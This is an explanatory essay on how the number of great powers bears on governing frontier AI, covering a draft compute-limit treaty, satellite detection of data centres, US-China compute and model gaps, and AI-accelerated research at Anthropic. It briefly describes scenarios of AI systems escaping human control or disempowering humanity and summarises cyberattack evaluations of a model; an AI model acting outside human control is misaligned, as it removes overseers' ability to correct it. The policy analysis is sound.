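# One superpower, two or many: how the distribution of world power affects the governing of AI and other catastrophic risks

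## What a pole is and what governing a technology takes

In the study of international relations, polarity is the number of states in the top rank of world power. A unipolar world has one such state, a bipolar world has two, and a multipolar world has three or more. The standard example of bipolarity is the Cold War between the United States and the Soviet Union. Scholars have mostly used the idea to study wars and alliances, but it also matters for controlling dangerous technologies, because a rule against a technology does little unless somebody can enforce it everywhere.

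Suppose a company or government is building an AI system that could do enormous harm. Who could stop the project, whatever country it is in? Does the answer change if the world has one great power, two, or six? Answering these questions requires a clear idea of what a great power is and what stopping such a project would involve.

### Poles and superpowers

The usual definition of a pole goes back to Kenneth Waltz's *Theory of International Politics* (1979). *Unipolarity, State Behavior, and Systemic Consequences* (Ikenberry, Mastanduno and Wohlforth, 2009) explains that a pole holds an especially large share of the resources states use to achieve their goals and excels in every component of state power: population and territory, natural resources, the economy, the armed forces and the competence of institutions. Excelling in all of them is hard, even for a rich country. Japan had the second-largest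 economy among the major powers in 2006, but it spent only about 1 per cent of its output on defence, and few scholars would have called it a pole.

To be a pole, a state must be clearly stronger than the states below it. No fixed number of soldiers or dollars is enough, so a country can stop being a pole while growing richer. This standard can be hard to apply. During the Cold War, analysts argued over whether the Soviet Union had the full set of strengths, and Ikenberry and colleagues accept that at some times nobody will be able to say how many poles there are.

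"Superpower" is a newer word that adds the idea of reach. O'Brien, in *The legacies of super power*, traces it to the American scholar William T. R. Fox, who in 1944 defined a superpower as "great power plus great mobility of power". A superpower can use its armies and money anywhere in the world, while a pole may be strong mainly in its own region. Fox named three superpowers in the title of his book *The Super-Powers: The United States, Britain, and the Soviet Union*, reviewed by Hall (1944). By about 1950, most lists no longer included Britain.

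Two writers have proposed labels for worlds that fit none of the standard types. Huntington's *The Lonely Superpower* (1999) describes a "uni-multipolar" world, in which a single superpower needs the help of some other major states to settle important issues but can block what those states try to settle without it. Haass (2008) used "nonpolarity" for a world in which dozens of actors, many of them not states, hold meaningful power.

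### Resources, influence and leadership

Much of the disagreement over whether the world is unipolar comes from people measuring different things. Some measure a state's resources. Others measure its influence, meaning what it gets other states to do and therefore how far events turn out as it wishes. Still others measure something narrower that scholars call hegemony, which is leadership in shaping the rules that other states follow.

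Huntington and two of his critics disagreed about what "unipolar" means. Huntington reserved the word for a world where one superpower could settle important issues alone and no coalition could prevent it. He thought ancient Rome came close to this and the United States of 1999 did not. Brooks and Wohlforth (2002), in *American Primacy in Perspective*, replied that he had changed the standard. When the columnist Charles Krauthammer announced a "unipolar moment" at the end of the Cold War, he had meant only that one pole was left, and nobody had ever expected earlier leading states to get every outcome they wanted on their own. They pointed out that the United States was about to spend more on defence than the next 15 to 20 countries combined.

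Both sides described the United States accurately, but Brooks and Wohlforth measured its resources and Huntington measured its influence. Huntington had good examples of the limits of that influence, such as Fidel Castro, who had by then outlasted eight American presidents. The resource definition is better for the present question because if "unipolar" already means "able to settle any issue alone", a unipolar world can stop a dangerous AI project by definition.

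A state can have overwhelming resources and still not lead in making rules. Huntington found the United States nearly alone in the 1990s on issues including the treaty against land mines and the plan for an international war crimes tribunal. In both cases, the United States opposed rules that other governments were writing.

### Frontier AI, transformative technology and catastrophic risk

Frontier AI means the most capable AI systems at a given time, but definitions vary. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) sorts the competing definitions into groups. One compares a system with the best existing models, and companies adopted a version of it at the Seoul AI summit in 2024. Another adds dangerous capabilities as a criterion. Governments often prefer a third, based on how much computation went into training. One reason lawmakers prefer a numerical threshold is that the comparative standard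 changes every few months. Some critics reject the phrase "frontier AI" as hype that draws attention away from harms already happening.

A transformative technology changes the economy, war or politics as deeply as industrialisation did. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined "transformative AI" as AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, or larger. By 2019, people were already comparing AI with electricity and worrying about mass surveillance, but *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) judged that such effects still fell far short of this threshold.

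A catastrophic risk is a danger that could kill a large part of humanity or permanently take away its power over its own future. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, think humanity could probably survive AI-assisted wars, cyberattacks and biological weapons, terrible as they might be. They are more worried about AI that permanently disempowers people, because nobody could undo that. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, use "loss of control" for a related scenario in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and there is no clear way to regain it.

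### Four tasks and one simple limit

Governing a technology takes four abilities: agreeing on a rule, detecting breaches, enforcing the rule at home and enforcing it abroad. A limit on the size of AI training runs illustrates all four. A model learns during training, when computers adjust its weights, which are billions of internal numbers. Engineers measure the size of a run in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic.

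Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in the United States have drafted a treaty around such a limit. It would ban any run above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Smaller runs would be unrestricted. The draft is advocacy that aims to halt progress towards superintelligence (AI far better than people at all mental work), perhaps for decades. Readers who disagree with that goal can still use the draft as a worked example, because it is unusually specific about who would have to do what.

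**Agreeing.** The parties must settle on a ceiling for the computation used in a training run, and experts disagree widely about where to set it. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements. Four of them name a ceiling, and these range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. Scher and colleagues admit that nobody knows at what size a run becomes dangerous. They chose a low figure out of caution, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, had already exceeded it.

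The threshold also becomes outdated as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that better algorithms have cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by about two-thirds each year. At that pace, what takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would take about 10²² in a little over four years, which is below the monitored level. The draft therefore also restricts some AI research and lets a small council, at first just the United States and China, change the thresholds quickly.

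Scher and colleagues estimated in late 2025 that if the United States alone paused AI development, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused without enforcing the pause on everyone else, others might catch up in a couple of years. These are rough guesses based on the gaps between models at the time, but the reasoning behind them is hard to dispute. Restraint by one competitor mostly helps the next, so a limit has to bind every competitor at once. Scher and colleagues also wrote that neither Washington nor Beijing was worried enough in mid-2025 to accept such a limit.

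**Detecting.** Koopmanschap and Barten find that satellites can reliably spot a data centre with about 10,000 H100s, the Nvidia chip commonly used as a unit of count, because it draws around 10 megawatts and needs conspicuous cooling equipment. The cooling for 1,000 chips looks like that of a hospital or hotel, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre shipping container. The 10,000 figure comes from a single piece of open research, and intelligence agencies may do better, but it assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. If the owner is trying to hide it, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out secret sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

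A cluster too small for satellites to find reliably could still break the treaty's limit. An H100 performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second at full speed, so a thousand of them, running at 40 per cent of that, would complete a forbidden 10²⁴ FLOP in about a month. Satellites reliably find clusters ten times that size. Inspectors would need other evidence, such as sales records, electricity bills, informers and the tracking of chips from the factory onwards. A state can use satellites without anyone's permission, but it needs access to airspace for surveillance flights and the local utility's help to get power records.

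**Enforcing at home.** Each government has to control the companies and laboratories on its own territory. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, any group of more than 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be kept in a monitored facility, with inspectors on site at first. Koopmanschap and Barten expect this to work technically, because someone can cut the power to the building if all other checks fail. They set aside the legal and commercial obstacles, as well as how the United States and China would each verify that the other was policing its own firms. Enforcement would also reduce liberty. Scher and colleagues concede that a state could abuse its ability to track chips and researchers, though they think an unregulated race would concentrate power more.

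A limit on training does not affect models that already exist, and an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, cannot be recalled. Scher and colleagues want the limit in place before anyone trains a dangerous system, because afterwards governments would have to police the use of AI as well as its creation.

**Enforcing abroad.** Some projects will be in countries that never signed an agreement, or that signed one and cheated. The mildest response is to withhold supplies. Koopmanschap and Barten note that one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, the Taiwanese firm TSMC fabricates nearly all of those chips, and three firms make the special memory they need. A supply-chain step with so few suppliers is called a chokepoint, and whoever controls it can put pressure on others by threatening to cut them off. The next steps are diplomacy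 and sanctions, though Huntington warned that sanctions work only when other countries support them. Beyond sanctions, Scher and colleagues mention disrupting a project by "other means", but don't specify which.

The response to a violation is the least developed part of the technical literature. Koopmanschap and Barten end their analysis at detection and leave the response to others. Yet the distribution of power matters especially for the response, because a small state that breaks the limit poses a very different problem from a nuclear-armed pole that does so. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that leaders who fear a covert project might consider abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

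### The distribution of power since 1900

Historians of the subject agree on most of the count up to the turn of this century.

| Period | Distribution | States in the top rank |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 to 1945 | Multipolar | Four or more |
| About 1950 to 1991 | Bipolar | United States and Soviet Union |
| 1990s and early 2000s | Unipolar, by most counts | United States |
| Present | Disputed | United States; perhaps China; perhaps others |

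The American lead after 1991 had no close precedent. Britain was the leading commercial and naval power in the early 1870s, but Brooks and Wohlforth point out that France and Russia both spent more on their militaries and that the American economy already matched Britain's. In 2006, according to figures collected by Ikenberry and colleagues, the United States had roughly a quarter of world output and 46 per cent of world military spending.

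Scholars disagreed early on about how long this would last. Huntington expected one or two uni-multipolar decades and then a truly multipolar century. By 2008 Haass thought unipolarity was over, but a year later Ikenberry and colleagues still found only one pole and no other state close to becoming one. The argument has sharpened since then, mainly because of China. Brooks and Wohlforth reported in 2002 that China's intelligence agency expected the country to have between a third and a half of American capabilities by 2020. In 2025 Scher and colleagues called the United States and China the world's "preeminent superpowers", though they were writing about AI, where those two countries are furthest ahead of the rest. Whether China counts as a pole overall depends on what one measures and how far it still trails the United States.

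## Counting the powers in 2026

An analyst using only public statistics can rank China anywhere from first in the world to a distant third, depending on how much weight they give to population size, wealth per person, military strength and good relations with other states.

### Measures of national power

The simplest measure is gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces in a year, which limits how much its government can tax and spend. In *The Long Unipolar Moment?* (Shifrinson 2023), a debate in *Foreign Affairs*, Anne-Marie Slaughter cited International Monetary Fund figures for 2023, at market exchange rates, of $26.9 trillion for the United States, $19.4 trillion for China and $17.8 trillion for the European Union. India and Japan had between $3 trillion and $5 trillion each. The Fund's estimates for 2025 put the United States above $30 trillion and China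 still near $19 trillion. But prices are lower in China, and economists who adjust for this find that its economy overtook the American one in the 2010s.

Military spending shows how much of a country's wealth its government turns into military force. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute put the world total for 2024 at about $2.7 trillion, of which the United States spent 37 per cent and China 12 per cent. The EU's members together spent slightly more than China, but divided the money among 27 separate forces. These figures are a rough guide, because a Chinese soldier costs much less than an American one and outsiders have to estimate part of China's military spending.

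The Composite Index of National Capability (CINC) comes from the Correlates of War project, which the political scientist J. David Singer founded to study wars since 1816. It combines total population, urban population, iron and steel production, energy consumption, military spending and military personnel. A state's score is the average of its shares of the six world totals. A country with 20 per cent of the world's people, 50 per cent of its steel and 10 per cent of everything else would score (20 + 50 + 10 + 10 + 10 + 10) ÷ 6, or about 18 per cent. China has led this index since the 1990s. In the 2010s it held more than a fifth of the world total, against roughly a seventh for the United States. The index gives no credit for a chip industry, but a larger population raises a country's score even if the added people are poor farmers. The published data end in 2016.

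Michael Beckley, a political scientist at Tufts University, objected that such measures count a country's resources without subtracting what it needs to run itself. A government with a billion poor people has to feed, police and administer them before it can spend anything on power abroad. Nineteenth-century China had a bigger economy than Britain and still lost two wars to it. In 2018 Beckley proposed multiplying GDP by GDP per head. On the 2023 figures above, the United States scores about eight times as high as China and three times as high as the EU. With GDP adjusted for local prices, the American lead over China drops below three to one.

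The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, scores 27 countries and territories in its Asia Power Index. Four measures of resources make up 55 per cent of each score, and measures of influence, such as trade ties, defence partnerships and diplomacy, make up the other 45 per cent. The index covers only power in Asia, so it leaves out the EU and understates Russia's power. Lowy's Global Diplomacy Index counts embassies, consulates and other posts. In 2024 China had 274 and the United States, in second place, had 271.

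| Measure | United States | China | EU | India | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP, 2023, in trillions of dollars | 26.9 | 19.4 | 17.8 | about 3.7 | about 2.1 |
| Share of world military spending, 2024 | 37% | 12% | about 13% | 3% | 5.5% |
| CINC, rank in the 2010s | 2nd | 1st | not counted as one | 3rd | 4th |
| GDP × GDP per head, 2023, United States = 100 | 100 | 12 | 33 | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| Asia Power Index, 2024, out of 100 | 81.7 | 72.7 | not covered | 39.1 | 31.1 |

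India's rank varies the most across the measures. Its large population puts it third on CINC but last of the five on Beckley's measure. The United States ranks first or second on every measure.

None of these measures deserves much trust by itself. Brooks and Wohlforth warned in 2016 that an index designed to compare distant periods will miss changes in where power comes from. In the later Cold War, the standard indices left out economic globalisation and the growing complexity of military technology, so analysts who relied on them missed changes that were undermining the Soviet Union. CINC ranked the Soviet Union above the United States for most of the 1970s and 1980s.

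### Is the United States still the only pole?

In the same 2016 article, Brooks and Wohlforth placed China "in a class by itself", well above Germany, Japan and Russia but far below the United States. They expected it to stay there for a long time because China started from a much lower technological level than earlier challengers had, and the American military lead was larger than any previous leader's. Turning economic strength into military strength had also become harder, since a government can't get stealth aircraft or quiet submarines just by adding steel and men, as it once could with a great army.

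Brooks and Wohlforth restated the case in *The Myth of Multipolarity* (2023), after seven more years of Chinese growth. They now described the world as one of "partial unipolarity", meaning that the American lead had narrowed since the 1990s but remained substantial. They also pointed out that other states were doing little to balance against the United States, which means arming or forming alliances to restrain the strongest power. They argued that poles do this constantly in bipolar and multipolar periods.

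Joshua Shifrinson of the University of Maryland replied that their own indicators showed the opposite. He accepted that the United States was the most powerful country but denied that a pole has to be roughly its equal. Austria-Hungary in 1914, imperial Japan and the Soviet Union were all much weaker than the strongest state at the time, yet historians count them as poles because other leading states had to reckon with them in peace and war. On technology, he thought a pole needs only enough "good enough" equipment to affect major decisions. He also saw plenty of balancing by the United States itself. Its defence budget was approaching $1 trillion, but American officials still doubted they could meet their commitments in Asia, Europe and the Middle East at once, and they were courting India and Japan as partners against China.

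In their rejoinder, Brooks and Wohlforth called this critique largely semantic. If a pole is any state that can influence others in peace and make a good showing in war, then Ukraine is a pole, and Iran and North Korea have been poles since the 1990s. The Cold War, which nearly everyone calls bipolar, would have had half a dozen poles. A definition that makes every period multipolar can't help explain how one period differs from another. But Brooks and Wohlforth accepted Shifrinson's account of the constraints on Washington and agreed that they were tighter than in the 1990s, though they thought them mild by historical standards. Even if Russia kept a fifth of Ukraine and China took Taiwan, they wrote, neither country's place in the world would really change.

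The two sides agree on most of the facts but disagree on how close to the leader a state must come to count as a pole. Brooks and Wohlforth are right that Shifrinson's threshold lets in too many states, but their own standard has a weakness too. They count the Soviet Union as a pole, though its economy was probably never much more than half the size of the American one. China's was 72 per cent of the American figure in 2023. If the Soviet Union qualified, it did so on its armed forces and nuclear arsenal, so the case against counting China as a pole has to rest on military reach and technology.

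One factual disagreement remains over whether the American technological lead would decide a war with China. Shifrinson doubts that it would, and no index can settle the question.

Slaughter objected that the charts leave out the EU. Including it, she argued, gives three giant economies, and the EU is also the world's most influential regulator. Brooks and Wohlforth answered that a real pole can mobilise its resources in every area at all times. The EU, they said, is a major force in trade and regulation but lacks a unified defence under a body able to act quickly. Whether the EU could mobilise its resources in this way is a factual question, and on defence the record so far favours Brooks and Wohlforth.

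Two other contributors thought the count was irrelevant. Bilahari Kausikan, formerly Singapore's top diplomat, argued that any state controlling an important resource has influence. Robert Keohane of Princeton said that in any relationship, the side that would suffer less from a break has the advantage, whatever its size. That idea applies well to the chokepoints in the supply of AI chips.

Other scholars reject the unipolar view but don't agree on an alternative. *America Is Too Scared of the Multipolar World*, an essay in Foreign Policy (2023), predicted either a bipolar world or a lopsided multipolar one, in which the United States would be the strongest of several powers, including Russia, India and possibly Brazil.

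### Compute, models, people and money

AI needs a separate count because its resources are spread so differently. Segal's *The AI Balance of Power*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, calls the AI world bipolar. It reports that the United States had about 75 per cent of the world's GPU cluster performance in May 2025 and China had 15 per cent. (GPUs are the chips that do most AI computing, and a cluster is a large group of them working together.) The figures come from the research group Epoch AI, which noted that Germany, Japan and France, long among the leaders in scientific supercomputing, had become marginal. *The AI Weekly* (2026), a newsletter from the bank MUFG, put the EU's share below 5 per cent. However, according to the website *US vs China*, Epoch's list of clusters covers only about 10 to 20 per cent of the world total, so the shares could be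 quite inaccurate.

Newer estimates of China's share are lower. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* includes an October 2026 estimate, based on customs records and domestic production, that 72 per cent of the AI compute added since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including chips China made itself. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* gives China about 11 per cent when compute is measured in electrical power. The two estimates are close, but both rely on Epoch's data.

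By a rough check, China has about 12 per cent of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, or about a third of all the compute there. China's total would then be around two million, out of a world total that Stanford HAI (2026), which publishes the annual *AI Index*, puts at 17.1 million. The smuggling figure is the least certain part of this calculation, since Epoch's range runs from 290,000 chips to 1.6 million. Epoch also points out that its smuggling estimates leave out computers abroad that Chinese companies rent, so a count of chips on Chinese soil understates what Chinese developers can use.

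China's chips are also less concentrated in giant sites. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the largest American one, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch expects Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Export controls account for part of the gap, and a change in them could quickly alter each country's share of AI compute.

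The two countries are closer in the number of notable models they produce. Segal counts 40 from the United States in 2024, 15 from China and three from Europe. The 2026 *AI Index*, as summarised by Caixin Global (2026), lists 50 American models and 30 Chinese ones. Deciding which models are notable takes some judgement, and a modest model adds as much to these counts as a world-leading one.

China's strongest area is its researchers. According to Segal, it trains close to half of the world's top AI researchers, though the United States attracts the most talented. Caixin Global reports that China also leads in publications, with 41 per cent of the top papers. The count of researchers depends on whether they are assigned to the country where they trained or the one where they work, and someone trained in Beijing and employed in California may yet move back.

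Money is the most unevenly divided resource. Private AI investment in 2025 was $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, a ratio of 23 to one, according to *US vs China*, which uses *AI Index* data. These figures leave out state funding, which matters more in China. Sales comparisons are less affected by this omission, and Epoch AI finds that China's six leading AI firms together earn about 10 per cent as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do.

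India and Russia barely appear in any of these counts. Segal lists India with the EU, the Gulf states, Japan and South Korea as middle powers that hope to gain an edge in some part of the industry, such as data centres, energy or talent. He is unsure whether they can, because the cost of building frontier models may keep rising beyond what they can afford.

### How far behind are Chinese models?

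During 2026, journalists reported both that China had caught up and that it had fallen far behind. The reports differed partly because China's relative position changed and partly because they were based on different tests.

Researchers can measure the gap in months by asking how long ago the best American model was as good as today's best Chinese model. Epoch AI does this with an index that combines many tests. From 2023 to December 2025, every model at the frontier was American, and Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14. In April 2026 the US government's testing centre, CAISI, judged the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro to be about eight months behind.

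Researchers can also compare models' scores at a single moment, and by that measure the gap looked small for much of the year. The *AI Index* put the difference between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7 per cent in the spring, using ratings from Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' answers. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reported that Bloomberg Intelligence's separate measure of the gap fell to 6 per cent in June, after averaging 10 to 15 per cent over the previous year. In July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which beat leading American models in Arena's test of web page coding. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) described the effect on Silicon Valley. As late as October, the Chinese state newspaper China Daily put the gap at about 3 per cent and called it the lowest on record in *China narrowing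 AI gap with US* (2026).

Harder tests found a gap between Kimi K3 and the best American models that voters choosing the nicer of two web pages can't detect. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes how British and American government testers set Kimi K3 to attack a simulated company network in 32 steps. It reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. On 41 tasks that involved exploiting flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target, while the best models did so on 20 tasks on average. Kimi K3 was still far from harmless, since it completed the whole network attack once in ten tries.

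By December the gap in scores had widened as well. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google held all of the top ten places in the ranking by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, according to *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026), from the Chinese business site Huxiu. The best Chinese model, MiniMax-M4, came twelfth with 47 points, 18 behind the leader, compared with a gap of four points in January. Huxiu attributes part of the widening to a new version of the ranking, which gives more weight to unpublished questions and to long tasks that a model must complete alone. The rest reflects faster American progress. In little more than a month, the best American score rose by seven points and the best Chinese score by one.

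Estimates of the lag in months have changed less. The Decoder reported that the British institute put the lag of open-weight models at four to seven months, down from six to ten at the start of 2025. Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese. Epoch AI found that such models have lagged by an average of four months since January 2026. In late November, Ahmed (2026) wrote in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese developers could fall up to nine months behind. A lag of four to nine months is therefore a fair summary of 2026, with the latest evidence towards the upper end. If AI progress speeds up, the same lag in months will mean a larger gap in ability. Outsiders can test only the models that companies let them use, and the gap between unreleased models may be different.

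The lag is also a poor guide to how soon China would catch up if American companies stopped. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) divide Chinese capability into what China produces at home and what it derives from the United States through smuggled chips, espionage and distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. If American labs paused, Chinese labs would have no newer American models to distil, so the six months that Scher and colleagues gave for China to catch up during a US-only pause could be too short. Chinese progress also depends on access to chips. Moonshot expects the interval between its major releases to stretch from six months to 12 or more if it loses all its overseas computing, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*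 (2026).

### The effective number of powers

A single formula makes these distributions easier to compare. Economists use it to measure how concentrated a market is, and political scientists use it to count parties in a parliament. Take each country's share of the total, square it, add up the squares and divide 1 by the result:

N = 1 ÷ (s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …)

If four countries have equal shares of 0.25, the squares add up to 0.25, so N is 4. If two countries have shares of 0.9 and 0.1, the squares add up to 0.82, so N is only 1.2. Squaring gives large shares most of the weight and small ones almost none.

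For AI clusters in May 2025, the square of the American share is 0.75², or 0.5625, and the square of the Chinese share is 0.15², or 0.0225, for a sum of 0.585. The remaining 10 per cent is so thinly spread that it hardly changes the total, so N is 1.7. For the October 2026 shares of 72 and 10 per cent, the squares sum to 0.5284, and N is 1.9 if the other 18 per cent is also thinly spread.

| What is counted | US share | Chinese share | Effective number |
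|---|---|---|---|
| Private AI investment, 2025, these two countries only | 96% | 4% | 1.1 |
| AI cluster performance, May 2025 | 75% | 15% | 1.7 |
| Notable AI models, 2024, including Europe | 69% | 26% | 1.8 |
| AI compute added since 2022 | 72% | 10% | 1.9 |
| World military spending, 2024 | 37% | 12% | about 6 |
| World GDP, 2023, EU as one economy | 25% | 18% | about 7.5 |
| World GDP, 2023, EU members separately | 25% | 18% | about 9 |

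The counts differ mainly because the largest country's share varies between measures. Every country produces something, so even the biggest economy has only a quarter of world output, and dozens of mid-sized ones share the rest. Governments choose how much to spend on their armies, and the United States has long spent heavily. Its 46 per cent share of world military spending in 2006 would by itself have kept N below 5. Frontier AI needs enormous numbers of expensive chips, which very few companies outside the United States and China can buy and run.

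Most of the countries behind the effective number of nine for GDP lack the other strengths of a pole, so nine is not a count of poles. The formula can also mislead at the low end. If one state had 70 per cent of the world's compute and 30 others had 1 per cent each, N would be 2.0, the same as for two equal rivals. The rise from 1.7 to 1.9 is a mild case of this. China's share was lower in the newer estimate, and N rose only because the American share was lower too and third countries had more of the total. The two estimates also count different things, so the rise may not be real. On the October figures, the United States has about seven times as much compute as China, so Segal's word "bipolar" describes who builds the leading models better than it describes who owns the machines.

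## How AI could concentrate power or spread it

The United States has much more compute than China, but its best models are only a few months ahead. A leader in AI can use its models to build better models or a larger economy, so a small lead may grow into a big one. But copying an advance usually costs much less than making it, so rivals may instead catch up. The number of great powers in 2040 could depend on whether the leader advances faster than its rivals can copy.

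### The cost of staying at the frontier

Most countries cannot afford to develop frontier AI. Segal reports that the US government put about $3.3 billion into non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year, a small fraction of American private investment. He quotes OpenAI researchers who think private spending on advanced AI may now exceed the military research budget of nearly every country. A government that wanted its own frontier developer would have to keep spending on this scale, because models become outdated within months.

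Money also can't buy everything AI needs at once. In *AI Sovereignty*, Clancy and Naugle (2026) trace how a country's AI power depends on chips, electricity, water and skilled workers. Some of these take longer to expand than others, so a country with plenty of chips can still stall while it waits for power stations. They expect growth to follow an S-shaped curve, fast at first and then flattening as something runs short, though foreign supplies can postpone the flattening. Their model is a diagram of causes and effects without numbers, so it doesn't show at what level growth would slow. But such shortages would hold back the leader as well as its followers.

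### AI that speeds up AI research

AI models already write code, run experiments and suggest improvements to the next models, which then do the same work better. If this feedback loop is strong enough, the company with the best model improves its models fastest, and its lead grows even if its rivals have as many chips.

The best outside evidence on the loop comes from METR, a Californian non-profit that evaluates AI. Between August and October 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, let METR study its internal data and interview its staff. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

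The main measure is an index that combines many tests. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), Anthropic's scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because other companies tune their models more closely to the tests. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration.

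*Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR confidently ruled out growth in training compute as the cause of the doubling. METR also found no shortage of computing power or data holding Anthropic back. But the doubling applies to well-specified tasks that a computer can grade, and progress on messier work may be slower. AI could not yet make major contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, though Anthropic's researchers saw signs that this might change soon.

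Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. A companion document, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), finds it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold by July.

Cotra (2026) estimates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that researchers would have to work about ten times as fast for overall AI progress to double in speed. Capability depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, so if compute grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve roughly two to three times as fast. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter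 equally, which means progress rises only with the square root of labour, so researchers would have to work four to nine times as fast. The estimate rises to about ten because good ideas also become harder to find. It would be higher if experiments matter more than labour. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

If AI speeds up AI research, it could widen the gap between countries. Suppose a Chinese developer is eight months behind an American one, and AI then doubles the American developer's speed while the Chinese developer continues at its old pace. Over the next year, the American developer makes as much progress as it would have made in 24 months at the old pace, while the Chinese developer makes 12 months' worth. The gap in ability grows from eight months of old-pace progress to 20. The lag in calendar time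 grows only from eight months to ten, because the American developer passed the Chinese developer's new level ten months earlier. The example unrealistically assumes that the Chinese developer gets no help from AI, when Chinese developers can use their own models and some American ones for research.

An American company that withholds its best model can still use it for research, while rivals can neither use the model nor copy its answers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that Anthropic could appear to have made a single jump and then returned to its old pace only if unreleased models are left out. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, the feedback loop in which AI helps build better AI.)

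### Could one economy outgrow the rest?

During the Industrial Revolution, the economies that industrialised pulled far ahead of the rest. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) says AI could have a similar effect, and describes American dominance in AI as the administration's goal.

A country with 26 per cent of world output produces about 0.35 times as much as the rest of the world combined (0.26 ÷ 0.74). To reach half of world output, it has to raise that ratio to 1. If the ratio grows by a factor of g each year, this takes ln(1 ÷ 0.35) ÷ ln(g) years. To reach 90 per cent, it has to raise the ratio to 9, which takes ln(9 ÷ 0.35) ÷ ln(g) years.

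| Growth factor relative to the rest, per year | Years to reach half of world output | Years to reach 90 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 1.03 | 35 | 110 |
| 1.1 | 11 | 34 |
| 1.3 | 4 | 12 |

If the rest of the world grows by 3 per cent a year, a factor of 1.1 means growth of about 13 per cent in the leading country, and a factor of 1.3 means about 34 per cent. In its fastest decades, China reached a factor of roughly 1.07 by catching up with richer countries, which a leader can't do.

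The sum leaves out any reason why the leader should keep growing faster. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay that its author calls speculative, offers one. At present a country can't turn extra output directly into extra workers. If AI and robots could do nearly all work, it could, and the extra workers would produce still more output. Growth would then speed up as an economy got larger. The essay uses the equation

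Y(t) = Y₀ ÷ (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is an economy's starting size, t is time in years and k is a constant. The growth rate at any moment is k times the economy's current size. Take two blocs that don't trade with each other, one with 60 per cent of world output growing at 3 per cent a year and one with 40 per cent growing at 2 per cent. After 20 years the larger bloc has 69 per cent, after 30 years it has 86 per cent, and after 33 years it has 98 per cent. Soon afterwards the equation gives infinite output, so it can't hold all the way. Most economists, as Forethought acknowledges, don't expect AI to accelerate growth much at all.

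Trade weakens the argument that a single country could outgrow the rest of the world. If the United States had a quarter of world output and all other countries traded freely with each other, they would form the larger economy and grow faster. A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output to outgrow the others. Forethought thinks the United States could reach that share. Britain's share of the world economy rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and a comparable rise would take the United States to about 70 per cent. (This multiplies the ratio of American output to everyone else's by eight, since eight times a quarter would exceed world output.) The United States and its allies together already have more than half.

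No country makes everything it needs. A United States cut off from ASML, for example, would have to rediscover how to build chip-printing machines. Forethought imagines that a sudden end to trade might cut everyone's output to a third. But it thinks the leading country might accept that loss if its economy were doubling every year or faster, or might threaten to stop trading to get better terms.

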